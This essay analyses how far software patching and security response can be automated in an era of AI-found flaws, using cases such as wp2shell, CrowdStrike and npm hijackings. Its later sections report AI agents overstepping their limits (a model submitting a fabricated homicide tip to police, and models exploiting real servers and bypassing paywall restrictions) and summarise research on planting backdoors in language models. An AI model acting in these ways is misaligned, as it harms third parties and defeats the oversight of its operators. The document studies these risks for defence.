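The Glasswing firms gained from having a better model than everyone else. On a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57, compared with 41 for the best public model from another American company and 21 for a leading Chinese open model. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones in cyber ability. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have had an equally good open model between August and November 2026. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC had warned that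 capable open-source models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

A head start of that length is short given how long updates take. Before the launch, Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported by the Zero Day Initiative. Adding 43 days for customers to install the fix gives about five months. With a seven-month head start, a firm has to find a flaw within the first two months for its typical customer to install the fix before attackers catch up. With a four-month head start, attackers catch up before that customer has installed the fix, even if the firm found the flaw on the first day. Firms may fix flaws they discover themselves faster, but many customers take longer than 43 days to install a fix.

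Even after the head start ends, firms could still benefit from searching new code for flaws before releasing it. If a firm removes a flaw before release, customers never have to install a patch for it. The firm only needs a model about as good as the attackers' models to do this. Code already in use is harder to protect, because each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed.

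Early access also helps only some defenders directly. Giving it to major software makers is efficient because one fix can protect millions of customers, while a small company with no security staff could do little with the model itself. But excluding Chinese firms leaves gaps, because some of them make routers and cameras used around the world. Attackers take over such devices in large numbers and can use them to attack others.

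### Slow hardening and old equipment

Hardening is also slow, because the old hospital systems and factory machinery that are hard to patch are also hard to upgrade. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap". *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more.

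Owners can protect some old equipment without changing it. A hospital that can't patch a scanner may be able to put it behind a firewall that accepts connections only from the few computers that need it. A web firewall stopped the PaperCut agents at one target in a similar way. But the hospital first has to find out which computers need the scanner, and a mistake could interrupt patients' care.

Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Organisations may replace weak systems after an attack, but that does little for a hospital that has already lost its records, and an organisation short of money may restore the same weak systems.

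Even where equipment is modern, hardening is slow human work. Hutchins acknowledges that executives often see it as time-consuming, expensive and disruptive, and says this is one reason they buy detection products instead. Dividing up a large network could easily take a year, during which the company remains vulnerable, and many of the changes need approval because they might break something. Once finished, the work limits the damage from every later break-in, whereas a patch fixes only the flaws it was written for. The company must also maintain its hardening, because staff add machines and ask for exceptions, which can open gaps. Hutchins recommends exercises in which testers start from an ordinary employee's computer and try to reach whatever a real attacker would want, which would reveal those gaps.

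The objection is strongest for learned defences. A patch can close a particular route for good, but nobody knows how to do the same for a jailbreak filter. Retraining makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but there are endless ways to phrase a request, and some may still get through. An attacker who can try thousands of wordings an hour therefore keeps an advantage that hardening would remove in other systems.

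Defenders can sometimes rely less on the learned part. O'Brien recommends "default-deny", under which a computer runs only programs on an approved list. This blocks new malware without having to recognise it, though attackers can still misuse approved programs, and someone has to approve every legitimate new one. Limiting an AI agent's permissions works similarly. If an agent has no means of sending data outside the company, hidden instructions can't make it do so, however they are worded, but the agent can also do less for its owner. For a chatbot that knows dangerous biology, the harmful thing is the answer itself, so its developer can't remove the means of harm without also removing knowledge that legitimate users want.

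## How much of the update can be automated while people still decide what changes?

Hardening is slow and leaves gaps, so defenders will still need to make some updates quickly. They can automate part of that work and leave the rest to people. The table shows five arrangements, starting with the one that delegates least to machines.

| Arrangement | What people decide | What the machine decides | Clock it speeds up |
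|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | The rules, in advance | Whether a rule applies | Response |
| Automatic installation | What the fix is and whether to release it | When each computer gets it | Update (install) |
| AI-written fixes | Whether to accept each fix | How to repair the flaw | Update (build and test) |
| Bounded changes | Which kinds of change to allow, and later whether each one stays | Which change to make, and when | Update (approve), sometimes response |
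| Autonomous adaptation | The general aim | Everything else | Update (every step) |

An organisation can use several of these at once. It has reason to delegate more only if attackers can exploit the remaining delay and further delegation would remove it.

### Rules approved in advance

Suppose a company has a rule that if an office laptop starts trying stolen passwords on other machines, the security system cuts it off from the network and alerts the staff. People made all the difficult decisions when they wrote the rule, such as how suspicious the behaviour has to be and which machines to exempt (a hospital might exempt the computers in its operating theatres). During an attack, the system only has to check whether the rule's conditions hold.

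Automatic quarantine can make a response much faster. At the Dutch institute attacked in September, the response began 19 hours after detection, and a quarantine rule that covered the attacker's behaviour could have removed nearly all of that delay. But quarantine leaves the flaw open, so the attacker can return through another machine. If attackers return or change their methods before staff can install a lasting fix, defenders also need faster updates.

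### A forced update

In July 2026, WordPress, the free software behind a large share of the world's websites, released an urgent fix for two flaws nicknamed wp2shell. Together, they let anyone on the internet take over a standard site without a password. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that researchers at Searchlight Cyber discovered this using OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In an announcement that Aix-Marseille Université circulated to its staff, WordPress said that its team had forced the update on sites running affected versions. Site owners can normally turn off automatic updates, but kraft.blog (2021) explains that doing so does not block a forced one. People still approved the fix, but one team did so once on behalf of every site owner.

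Jong's *Ninety minutes* (2026) reports that Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress sites, saw the first real attacks about 90 minutes after the release. The fix had appeared in WordPress's public code an hour and a half before the release, so attackers had about three hours to study it. The table combines Jong's intervals with clock times from the security company Patrowl and from Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

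| 17 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 14:30 | The fix appears in WordPress's public code |
| 16:00 | WordPress releases the update and starts forcing it |
| 17:03 | Cloudflare deploys firewall rules against the attack |
| About 17:30 | Patchstack sees the first attacks |
| 18:53 | WordPress announces the fix on its public channels |
| 23:00–23:30 | First attacks by Patrowl's and Wordfence's records |

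If these times are right, the first attackers started before WordPress had announced the fix. But the widely quoted figure of 90 minutes comes from the earliest of three sightings, and Wordfence did not see mass exploitation until the next day. Tenable (2026) reports that several working exploits were public within hours and links that speed to AI tools.

Many sites had some protection before they had the patch. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote in *Important Security Update* (ma.tt, 2026) that the security team had worked with hosting companies and content networks to block the attack, and that this covered the vast majority of sites before the updates went out. According to Patrowl's timeline, Cloudflare's rules came an hour after the release but before the first known attack.

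A new firewall rule is an adaptation. People wrote Patchstack's rules, but its system decides where to apply them, switching a rule on at sites with a vulnerable version and off once they have the patch. The system blocked more than 65,000 attempts within days. Jong admits that Patchstack's first rules, like nearly everyone else's, had a gap, which attackers began using on 21 July. The rules had held for about four days, which was long enough for a forced update to reach most of the sites it could reach, but too short for an organisation that takes 43 days to update.

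Commercial policy caused a longer delay than any approval did. Wordfence gave its paying customers a firewall rule on 17 July but made users of its free version wait until 16 August.

Wiz measured how quickly organisations that use WordPress got rid of the vulnerable versions. Within 24 hours, the share with a vulnerable server exposed to the internet fell from 25% to 10%, while the share with a vulnerable copy anywhere fell only from 60% to 50%. An organisation leaves this second group when it has dealt with its last vulnerable copy, which is similar to how Verizon measures repairs. Only one in six of the organisations in that group did so within a day. Wiz doesn't separate forced updates from those that administrators installed themselves, so we can't attribute either fall entirely to the forced update.

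### The sites it missed

WordPress forces updates through its own updater, so it can't reach sites where the updater doesn't run. A report on WordPress Trac, the project's bug tracker, complains that the updater turns itself off when it detects version control, which developers use to track and undo changes to a site's code. nebula.design, a web agency, lists other sites where forced updates fail without warning: those with updates disabled in the configuration, those where WordPress lacks permission to change its own files, and those with very few visitors. (WordPress normally runs its scheduled tasks when somebody visits.)

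The University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned IT staff that sites on two of its hosting services wouldn't update automatically, and told them to act faster than the university's usual deadlines required. One of those services was Pantheon, a commercial host, whose notice *WordPress 7.0.2 Security Release now available* (2026) asked customers to apply the update themselves.

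Some of the sites that missed the update were probably among the best run. Roots, which makes tools for WordPress developers, recommends that professional sites test each update on a separate copy and have a person approve it before it goes live. Human approval delays the patch at such sites, and 90 minutes is very little time for testing and sign-off. Other sites had nobody to approve an update. CyCognito, which maps companies' exposed systems, found that the vulnerable site was rarely an organisation's main one. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes university department sites set up years ago by people who have since graduated.

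The outcome was better than the speed of the attacks would have led one to expect. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts, but not the surge in hacked sites or requests for help that Wordfence usually sees after a serious flaw. It credits the forced update, the coordinated firewall rules and the flaw's early discovery. This is one company's impression, and some attacks succeeded. Wiz saw several attackers take over sites, and UT Austin relays a count of more than 100 administrator accounts that attackers created on decoy sites. Still, the forced update was much faster than the US government's strictest deadline. CISA listed the flaws on 21 July and gave federal agencies three days to fix the more serious one, a week after the patch came out.

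Automatic installation still leaves some delay. If sites check for updates every 12 hours, at evenly spread times, about one in eight will have the patch after 90 minutes and five in eight after seven and a half hours. WordPress could shorten this delay by having sites check more often, without taking any decisions away from people.

Automatic installation also spreads any mistakes or malicious code that the publisher approves. In June, WordPress deliberately slowed automatic updates for plugins, the add-ons that other developers write. *Protect The Shire* (2026), its announcement, explains that a buyer with malicious intent had acquired some trusted plugins. Each new plugin version would wait up to 24 hours so that people and a review bot could check it. The announcement contrasts this with WordPress's core software, which already goes through several layers of human review. WordPress was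 therefore willing to install updates fastest where it trusted the approval most. It expects the wait for plugins to shrink to minutes as the checks improve.

Faster installation can't help when there is no fix to install. PHP's developers took 58 days from report to patch, and thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger have no recorded fix. If most of the delay comes from writing fixes, defenders have a reason to let AI write them.

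### Fixes written by AI

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether machines could find and patch software flaws. In the final in August 2025, systems built by seven teams worked without human help on 54 million lines of code from real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

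The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were in Java programs, and that the systems patched none of the six they found in C programs. This is a significant weakness because C programs are prone to memory errors.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost per successful task at about $152, but successful tasks included proofs that a flaw exists as well as patches, so this is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure is too high as a price per patch, because several teams often worked on the same flaw and they spent much of the money searching for flaws.

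The systems were autonomous only within the competition, though *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the challenge, calls them fully autonomous. No live service ran their patches, and the teams reported the real flaws to the projects' maintainers. The final showed that machines could write many patches quickly, even with the models of 2025, but it didn't test what happens if nobody checks those patches before they go live.

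Google has put AI-written patches into real software, with people still approving them. When it launched its CodeMender agent in October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and its researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. Google's July 2026 announcements describe much wider use but don't update that total. Customers can now run CodeMender on their own code, according to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026). The agent builds a working attack in an isolated environment to prove that a flaw is real, then writes and tests a fix. Developers review and approve each fix before it enters the code.

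CodeMender also now supplies patches for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for finding bugs in open-source projects, though only for memory errors in C and C++. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that the system tests whether each patch stops the crash without breaking anything else. A Google engineer then reviews the patch before the project's maintainer sees it. Google calls its review temporary, but the maintainer will still decide whether to accept the patch.

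The Chrome browser is the best evidence of how fast updates can be when a person still approves each fix. AI agents draft candidate fixes for most of its security flaws, choose the best one and write tests. A developer then reviews the result. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two recent releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. CodeMender and another Google tool also check new code every day, and in May they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users.

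Google takes one to two days to assess a flaw in Chrome, fix it, test the fix and release it. The update then takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. Someone who restarts once a week will wait three and a half days on average. Google is working on replacing parts of the browser while it runs, so that most updates won't need a restart. That would save this user more time than dropping the developer's review, which takes up only part of the one to two days.

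These accounts of CodeMender and Chrome come from Google, which sells CodeMender. An outside test of other models was much less encouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws disclosed in spring 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did, and the success rate was low. The title of Bressers's (2026) interview with one of the researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, gives a rough failure rate.

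Some of the patches blocked only one of several ways to exploit a flaw. Others passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a company that relied on tests alone would have installed them. The researchers deliberately chose complicated flaws, and newer models have come out since, so the failure rate for ordinary flaws is probably lower today. The two models also did most of the grading, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. The results are still a good reason to keep a skilled reviewer for difficult flaws.

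### Rubber stamps

As AI writes more patches, people have more to approve and are more tempted to approve them unread. The Cipher Brief contributor's most serious example comes from press reports that Israeli officers, under pressure to strike quickly in Gaza, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender faster than they could verify them. The contributor accepts that a hurried reviewer can still catch obvious mistakes, but says the reviewer can't check whether the system's reasoning was right.

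Software reviewers could end up in a similar position. Reviewing each of Chrome's 1,072 fixes for an hour would take one person about 27 working weeks, which a large team can share. At a minute each, the reviews would take about 18 hours, but a minute isn't enough to understand a complicated change to a browser. Google doesn't report how long its reviews take.

Checking a fix can take much less time than producing one. It might take a day to find the cause of a flaw, reproduce it and write the tests, but only ten minutes to read a short patch that comes with all of that. The reviewer can use those minutes to judge whether the patch removes the cause, which is hard to establish with tests. This gives reason to doubt the contributor's argument that reviewers either repeat the machine's work or add little.

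A fast approval can still be a careful one. An engineer can sensibly decide in ten seconds whether to disconnect a receptionist's laptop, because the question is simple and a mistake would do little harm, but ten seconds is not enough to review a 300-line patch. A company could test its reviewers by slipping patches with known faults into the queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the company has to give them more time or fewer patches, or find some other way to control what the machine does.

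### Reviewing changes afterwards

Another way is for people to set limits beforehand and review each change after it takes effect. For example, a company might let an AI agent install patches and tighten firewall rules on its web servers, but not delete data or touch the payment system. An engineer would review the agent's changes within two days and undo any bad ones. This is close to autonomous adaptation, since the agent chooses each change and nobody approves it first, but people have still approved the kinds of change it can make.

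Whether this is better than approval beforehand depends on how often the agent is wrong and how long its mistakes last. Suppose half of its patches fail to close the hole and a reviewer always notices. The table omits the time needed to replace a failed patch, which is the same in the first two cases.

| Arrangement | Average time the hole stays open |
|---|---|
| Review for two days, then install | 2 days |
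| Install at once, review within two days | 1 day |
| Install at once with no review, and notice failures after 30 days | 15 days |

Reviewing afterwards halves the exposure, because the good patches start working immediately and the bad ones last only until the review. Having no review at all is far worse than waiting for approval. It becomes better only if

*share of patches that fail × days before anyone notices < days that approval takes*

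If approval takes two days and a failed patch takes 30 days to notice, skipping approval is better only if fewer than 7% of patches fail. If approval takes two weeks, the limit rises to 47%. A very slow approval process can therefore be worse than none, even with a mediocre patch writer, but applying patches immediately and reviewing them afterwards would be better than either.

This calculation counts only how long the hole stays open and leaves out any damage from a bad patch, such as taking a service offline or destroying records. The Cipher Brief contributor therefore wants reversible actions treated separately from irreversible ones, and contained effects separately from those that spread. The contributor contrasts patching a flaw in an isolated system with choosing targets for a lethal strike.

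A company that lets an agent make changes and reviews them afterwards should set the agent's limits according to the possible consequences. Disconnecting a laptop is reversible and affects one person. Deleting suspicious files is irreversible unless there is a backup, and publishing a patch is irreversible because attackers can study it from then on. A reversible change may also have irreversible consequences. An engineer can reconnect a hospital's patient monitors in a second, but if they were offline for an hour, staff can't go back and respond to the alarms they missed. The company could contain the consequences further by having the agent change a few machines first.

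Mayoral-Vilches's tests on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawnmower suggest what an AI defender can do in seconds. He set an AI attacker on each robot, first without protection and then with his company's defence system, which combines a firewall and other fixed protections with a constantly running AI agent. With the system in place, the attacker achieved 14% of its objectives on the humanoid, down from 79%, and 8% on the mower, down from 75%. It never gained control of the defended robots' safety functions. The system flagged the attack in under eight seconds on the humanoid, which kept working, and in under 12 seconds on the mower, which stopped safely.

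Most of this was automatic containment, which belongs to the response clock. But Mayoral-Vilches also describes the defender closing an open service on the mower and replacing the encryption keys shared by all the humanoids of that model. Those are lasting changes to the defence, made at the speed of a response. A cautious company might not want an agent to replace the keys on its own, since a mistake could affect every robot in the fleet.

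The results are weak evidence for giving an agent that much freedom. They come from the company that makes the defence system, and Mayoral-Vilches calls the timings illustrative and doesn't give the number of trials. He compared unprotected robots with fully protected ones, so the firewall and other fixed protections may explain most of the difference. He also warns that the defending agent gives attackers a new target.

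He also cites a set of contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got in 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. An agent that patches quickly by breaking services can look better than it is, so a company that lets an agent patch within limits should check in its reviews whether the patches broke anything.

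### What would justify going further?

An agent can make changes within its limits without waiting for anyone. It has to wait only when an attack calls for a change outside those limits, which a person must decide whether to allow. If an on-call engineer takes 30 minutes to decide, autonomous adaptation would save that time.

This saving would matter only in an attack that does serious harm within half an hour, gets past automatic containment, and requires a kind of change that nobody has approved in advance. The wp2shell attacks began quickly, but firewall rules blocked most of them for days while a fix that people had approved installed automatically. If a company's agent repeatedly had to wait for approval before responding to attacks, the company could approve more kinds of change in advance, starting with the easiest to undo.

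## What goes wrong when updates or responses run without human approval?

How much more a company should let a security agent do without approval depends on how much damage unapproved changes do and how soon anyone notices. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software, because automatic updates were causing damage long before AI agents began writing them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty detection file that crashed Windows computers around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected machines. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

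CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how the file got out. A new version of the program itself goes through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Detection rules took a faster route because they have to keep up with attackers. An automatic checker examined each rule, and rules that passed went out without those stages. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program, but that didn't delay the rules, so those who did got the bad file too.

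The crash happened because the new type of rule had 21 inputs but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20, according to The Hacker News (2024). Sologic, a root-cause analysis firm, says the tests hadn't covered a rule that needed a particular value in the 21st input. One of the July rules did need it, so the program tried to read the missing value from outside its own data, and Windows crashed. The checker should have rejected the rule but had a bug of its own.

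CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Afterwards CrowdStrike promised to send rules to a small group of machines first and watch for trouble before widening the release. It also promised customers more control over when and where they receive rules. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the rest would have received a working rule a few hours late. That delay would have done very little harm, because the file was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods.

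Staged release doesn't need a person, because software can detect that the first machines have stopped responding. A person reading the file might well have missed the fault, but loading the file on a single Windows computer would very probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike listed "local developer testing" among its improvements. Staging works only for faults that show up quickly, so it would miss a rule that slowly fills a disk over a month.

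### Attacks through the update itself

Most programs contain packages, pieces of code that other people write and publish in shared registries. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check the registries and propose each new version to the developers who use the package. An attacker who takes over a popular package can therefore deliver malicious code as a routine update.

In September 2025, an attacker stole the login of one developer on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the attacker published malicious versions of about a dozen packages that together had more than two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions redirected cryptocurrency payments and stayed up for roughly two hours.

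Similar attacks continued through 2026. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages, according to Unit 42. Moses reports that Amazon has linked several recent npm compromises to a group connected with North Korea. In November, attackers misused the release process of the software project Ethersphere to distribute versions that stole cryptocurrency wallet keys (The Hacker News, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware*, 2026).

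Hijacked packages do far more damage than ones attackers create from scratch. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports on a study by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages. Only 7% were hijacked legitimate packages, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads at risk. Most hijackers used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged, so checking who published an update wouldn't have exposed them. A developer who approves the update usually sees a new version number and some release notes, and has little chance of spotting the malicious code.

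Many organisations install new versions quickly. Datadog, a software-monitoring company, found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one package within a day of its release.

### Waiting before installing

In November 2025, William Woodruff proposed that developers wait several days before installing any new version, so that others have time to find any malicious code in it. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week.

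daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* looked at 21 well-known incidents and concluded that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened two and done nothing about eight. By the same figures, a one-day wait would have blocked at least six and a three-day wait at least eight, so most of the benefit comes early. The author chose famous incidents and doesn't call this a controlled study. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise finds that people often discover malicious open-source packages much sooner than other compromises of software suppliers.

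The eight cases where waiting wouldn't have helped include the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had spent two years earning the project maintainer's trust. Patient attackers can outlast any reasonable wait, and if most defenders start waiting a week, more attackers will have reason to write code that stays inactive for longer than that.

Waiting also delays fixes. Attackers went after React2Shell within hours of its disclosure, so a company that waited a week to install the patch would have been exposed for nearly the whole week. To compare the risk of a malicious release with the risk of a late fix, suppose that of every 10,000 new releases, one is malicious and ten fix flaws that attackers are already using. Assume also that waiting a week avoids the malicious release four times out of five, and that each day an unpatched flaw has a 1% chance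 of leading to a break-in under light attack, or 50% under heavy attack.

| Policy | Break-ins avoided | Break-ins added, light attack | Break-ins added, heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a week for every release | 0.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| Wait a week, but install labelled security fixes at once | 0.8 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

Delaying every update does about as much good as harm under light attack, and far more harm than good under heavy attack. Exempting security fixes from the delay works much better. The second row assumes that one security fix in ten is released without a security label, and under heavy attack, delaying just those fixes is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting.

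GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a new version of a dependency, but it doesn't delay security updates. Security updates depend on a published security notice, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a malicious release urgent.

The unlabelled fixes are a real cost, however. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases that fixed flaws. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot, 73.2 days for those using its security updates and 10.4 days for those that had it propose every new version. The last group can receive a fix before anyone publishes a notice about the flaw, and a waiting period slows down exactly this route. But even if a seven-day wait raised their median to about 17 days, they would still be far ahead of the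 others. (Projects that configure Dependabot carefully may also be better run in general, so the tool can't take all the credit.)

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install first and get hurt. That would be a serious problem if only victims discovered malicious releases, but researchers and automatic scanners also examine new packages, and they don't have to use them in a live system. Many projects also weren't waiting, at least until GitHub changed its default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot adopted a cooldown in the ten months to April 2026, most commonly seven days.

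A waiting period gives many outsiders time to examine an update, so users don't have to rely on one company's approval. WordPress made a similar choice when it held back plugin updates for up to 24 hours. Both policies contradict the advice to update as fast as possible, but they make sense for the large majority of releases, which don't fix vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

### Training data from the attacker

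A detector that retrains on recent activity also learns from the attackers' activity. In 2009, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues showed how attackers could exploit this in a detector that looked for unusual traffic on a large network. The attackers add a little traffic at first and more each week. After each retraining, the detector accepts slightly more traffic as normal, until the real attack no longer stands out.

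Suppose a detector expects a server to send out 100 gigabytes a day, raises an alarm at 20% above that, and retrains every week on the previous week's traffic. A thief who suddenly takes an extra 100 gigabytes will set off the alarm. But if the thief raises the traffic by 15% a week, the detector will accept 201 gigabytes a day after five weeks. Adapting faster makes this detector easier to mislead, because if it retrained daily on the previous day's traffic, the thief would need only five days.

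Human approval of each new version might not help, because the reviewer would see only a 15% change each time. Comparing each version with the last one somebody examined thoroughly would be better. If the system had to pause for approval whenever the total change since that version exceeded 30%, it would pause in the second week. Rubinstein and colleagues instead proposed statistical methods that give unusual data less influence over the result.

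Language models are open to a related attack that needs little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They were trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a trigger phrase, which in this case would make the model write gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not.

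For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that attackers must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If attackers need only a fixed number of documents, a defender can't dilute the poison by adding clean data.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that was harder to notice than gibberish and closer to a security failure. They trained an existing chatbot model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when the trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an approver who tested it on ordinary ones would have seen nothing wrong. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened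 a backdoor.

It isn't clear how well the results of Souly and colleagues' chatbot poisoning experiment apply to defences that retrain themselves. If a jailbreak filter learns from users' requests, as Piet and colleagues' filter did, anyone who uses the chatbot can add text to its training data. But that filter chose its own labels, whereas the poisoned examples in Souly and colleagues' experiment included the answers the attacker wanted. Where poisoning is a danger, checking the data before training is more useful than approving the finished model, because a poisoned model can look normal in every test.

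### Setting off a defence on purpose

Attackers can also turn an automatic response against its owner. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the limit is five, someone who knows the usernames of 2,000 employees can lock them all out with 10,000 wrong guesses. Attackers can similarly exploit an agent that isolates any computer behaving suspiciously, possibly with more serious consequences. In Mayoral-Vilches's tests, the defended lawnmower stopped safely when it came under attack. Stopping protects anyone nearby, but it would also serve an attacker who wanted the mower out of action.

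A company can reduce this risk by limiting how many computers the system may shut down before a person has to approve more. With a limit of 20 an hour, a false alarm can't shut down a large office all at once. But if a real attacker reaches 200 computers, 180 of them must wait for approval, so the person has to be reachable within minutes. The company can also choose milder responses, such as a delay after each wrong password, which slows an attacker who is guessing passwords without locking the real employee out for the morning.

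### A false tip to the police

Agents sometimes do things their owners never meant to allow. The PaperCut attacker's agents, for example, broke into organisations in forbidden countries. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the report.

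Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police page with a witness form about an unsolved killing. It invented and submitted a sighting of someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

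According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic's test logs showed that the model had sent a tip to the police, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later, a delay described as "unacceptable". The tip did little harm only by luck, because the police had treated it as spam and never investigated.

A company that lets a security agent act first and reviews its work later depends on noticing mistakes promptly. The earlier comparison of approval with no review assumed that someone notices a failed patch after 30 days. If noticing took 72 days, dropping a two-day approval would be worthwhile only if fewer than 3% of patches failed. One late discovery in a test log shows that even a leading AI developer can take ten weeks to find out what its own agent did, though a single case can't establish a typical delay.

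An agent can keep to its task and still do things its owner would have forbidden. Anthropic's models had already reached outside systems during earlier tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic assessed the incidents and found that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises and never hid evidence of their actions. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

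Written instructions are a weak safeguard because their author has to anticipate everything that could go wrong. Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to approve ordinary actions, so the safeguard adds little delay to them.

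### Losses from haste and from delay

People who favour autonomy can reply that human approvers pass bad updates too. CrowdStrike's staff released the July file because they trusted the checker and because four earlier rules of the same type had worked. The maintainer of XZ Utils trusted the person who planted the backdoor. A reviewer would probably have missed most of the hijacked packages and the gradual poisoning. The police tip is the clearest exception, since anyone asked to approve it would surely have refused.

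They can also reply that delaying updates harms people. Faster updates would have protected any PaperCut users who meant to install the patch but hadn't done so in the four days before the attack.

CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was live for 78 minutes, affected far more machines than the PaperCut campaign, which hit at least 440 servers. But the comparison is unfair because a crashed computer usually comes back with its data intact, while stolen data can't be recovered. The CrowdStrike outage was also exceptional, whereas attackers exploit unpatched flaws every day.

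Rushed fixes may now be causing more outages. In November 2026, failures hit American banks, airlines and government agencies within days of each other, and Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks* notes that they included a nationwide halt to flights. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that officials denied any cyberattack, and its *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that officials later blamed that push. If they are right, rushed repairs caused the kind of disruption many people had feared from attackers. The repairs may still have had human approval, because people under pressure can approve bad changes quickly.

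There isn't enough data to add up the two kinds of loss, but a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. In the earlier example of a flaw under light attack, waiting two days for approval raised the chance of a break-in by about two percentage points. If half of all break-ins do serious damage, the wait raised the chance of a serious break-in by about one point. If an outage does a tenth as much harm as a serious break-in, skipping approval for that update is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of an outage by more than about ten points, which would be a very large increase.

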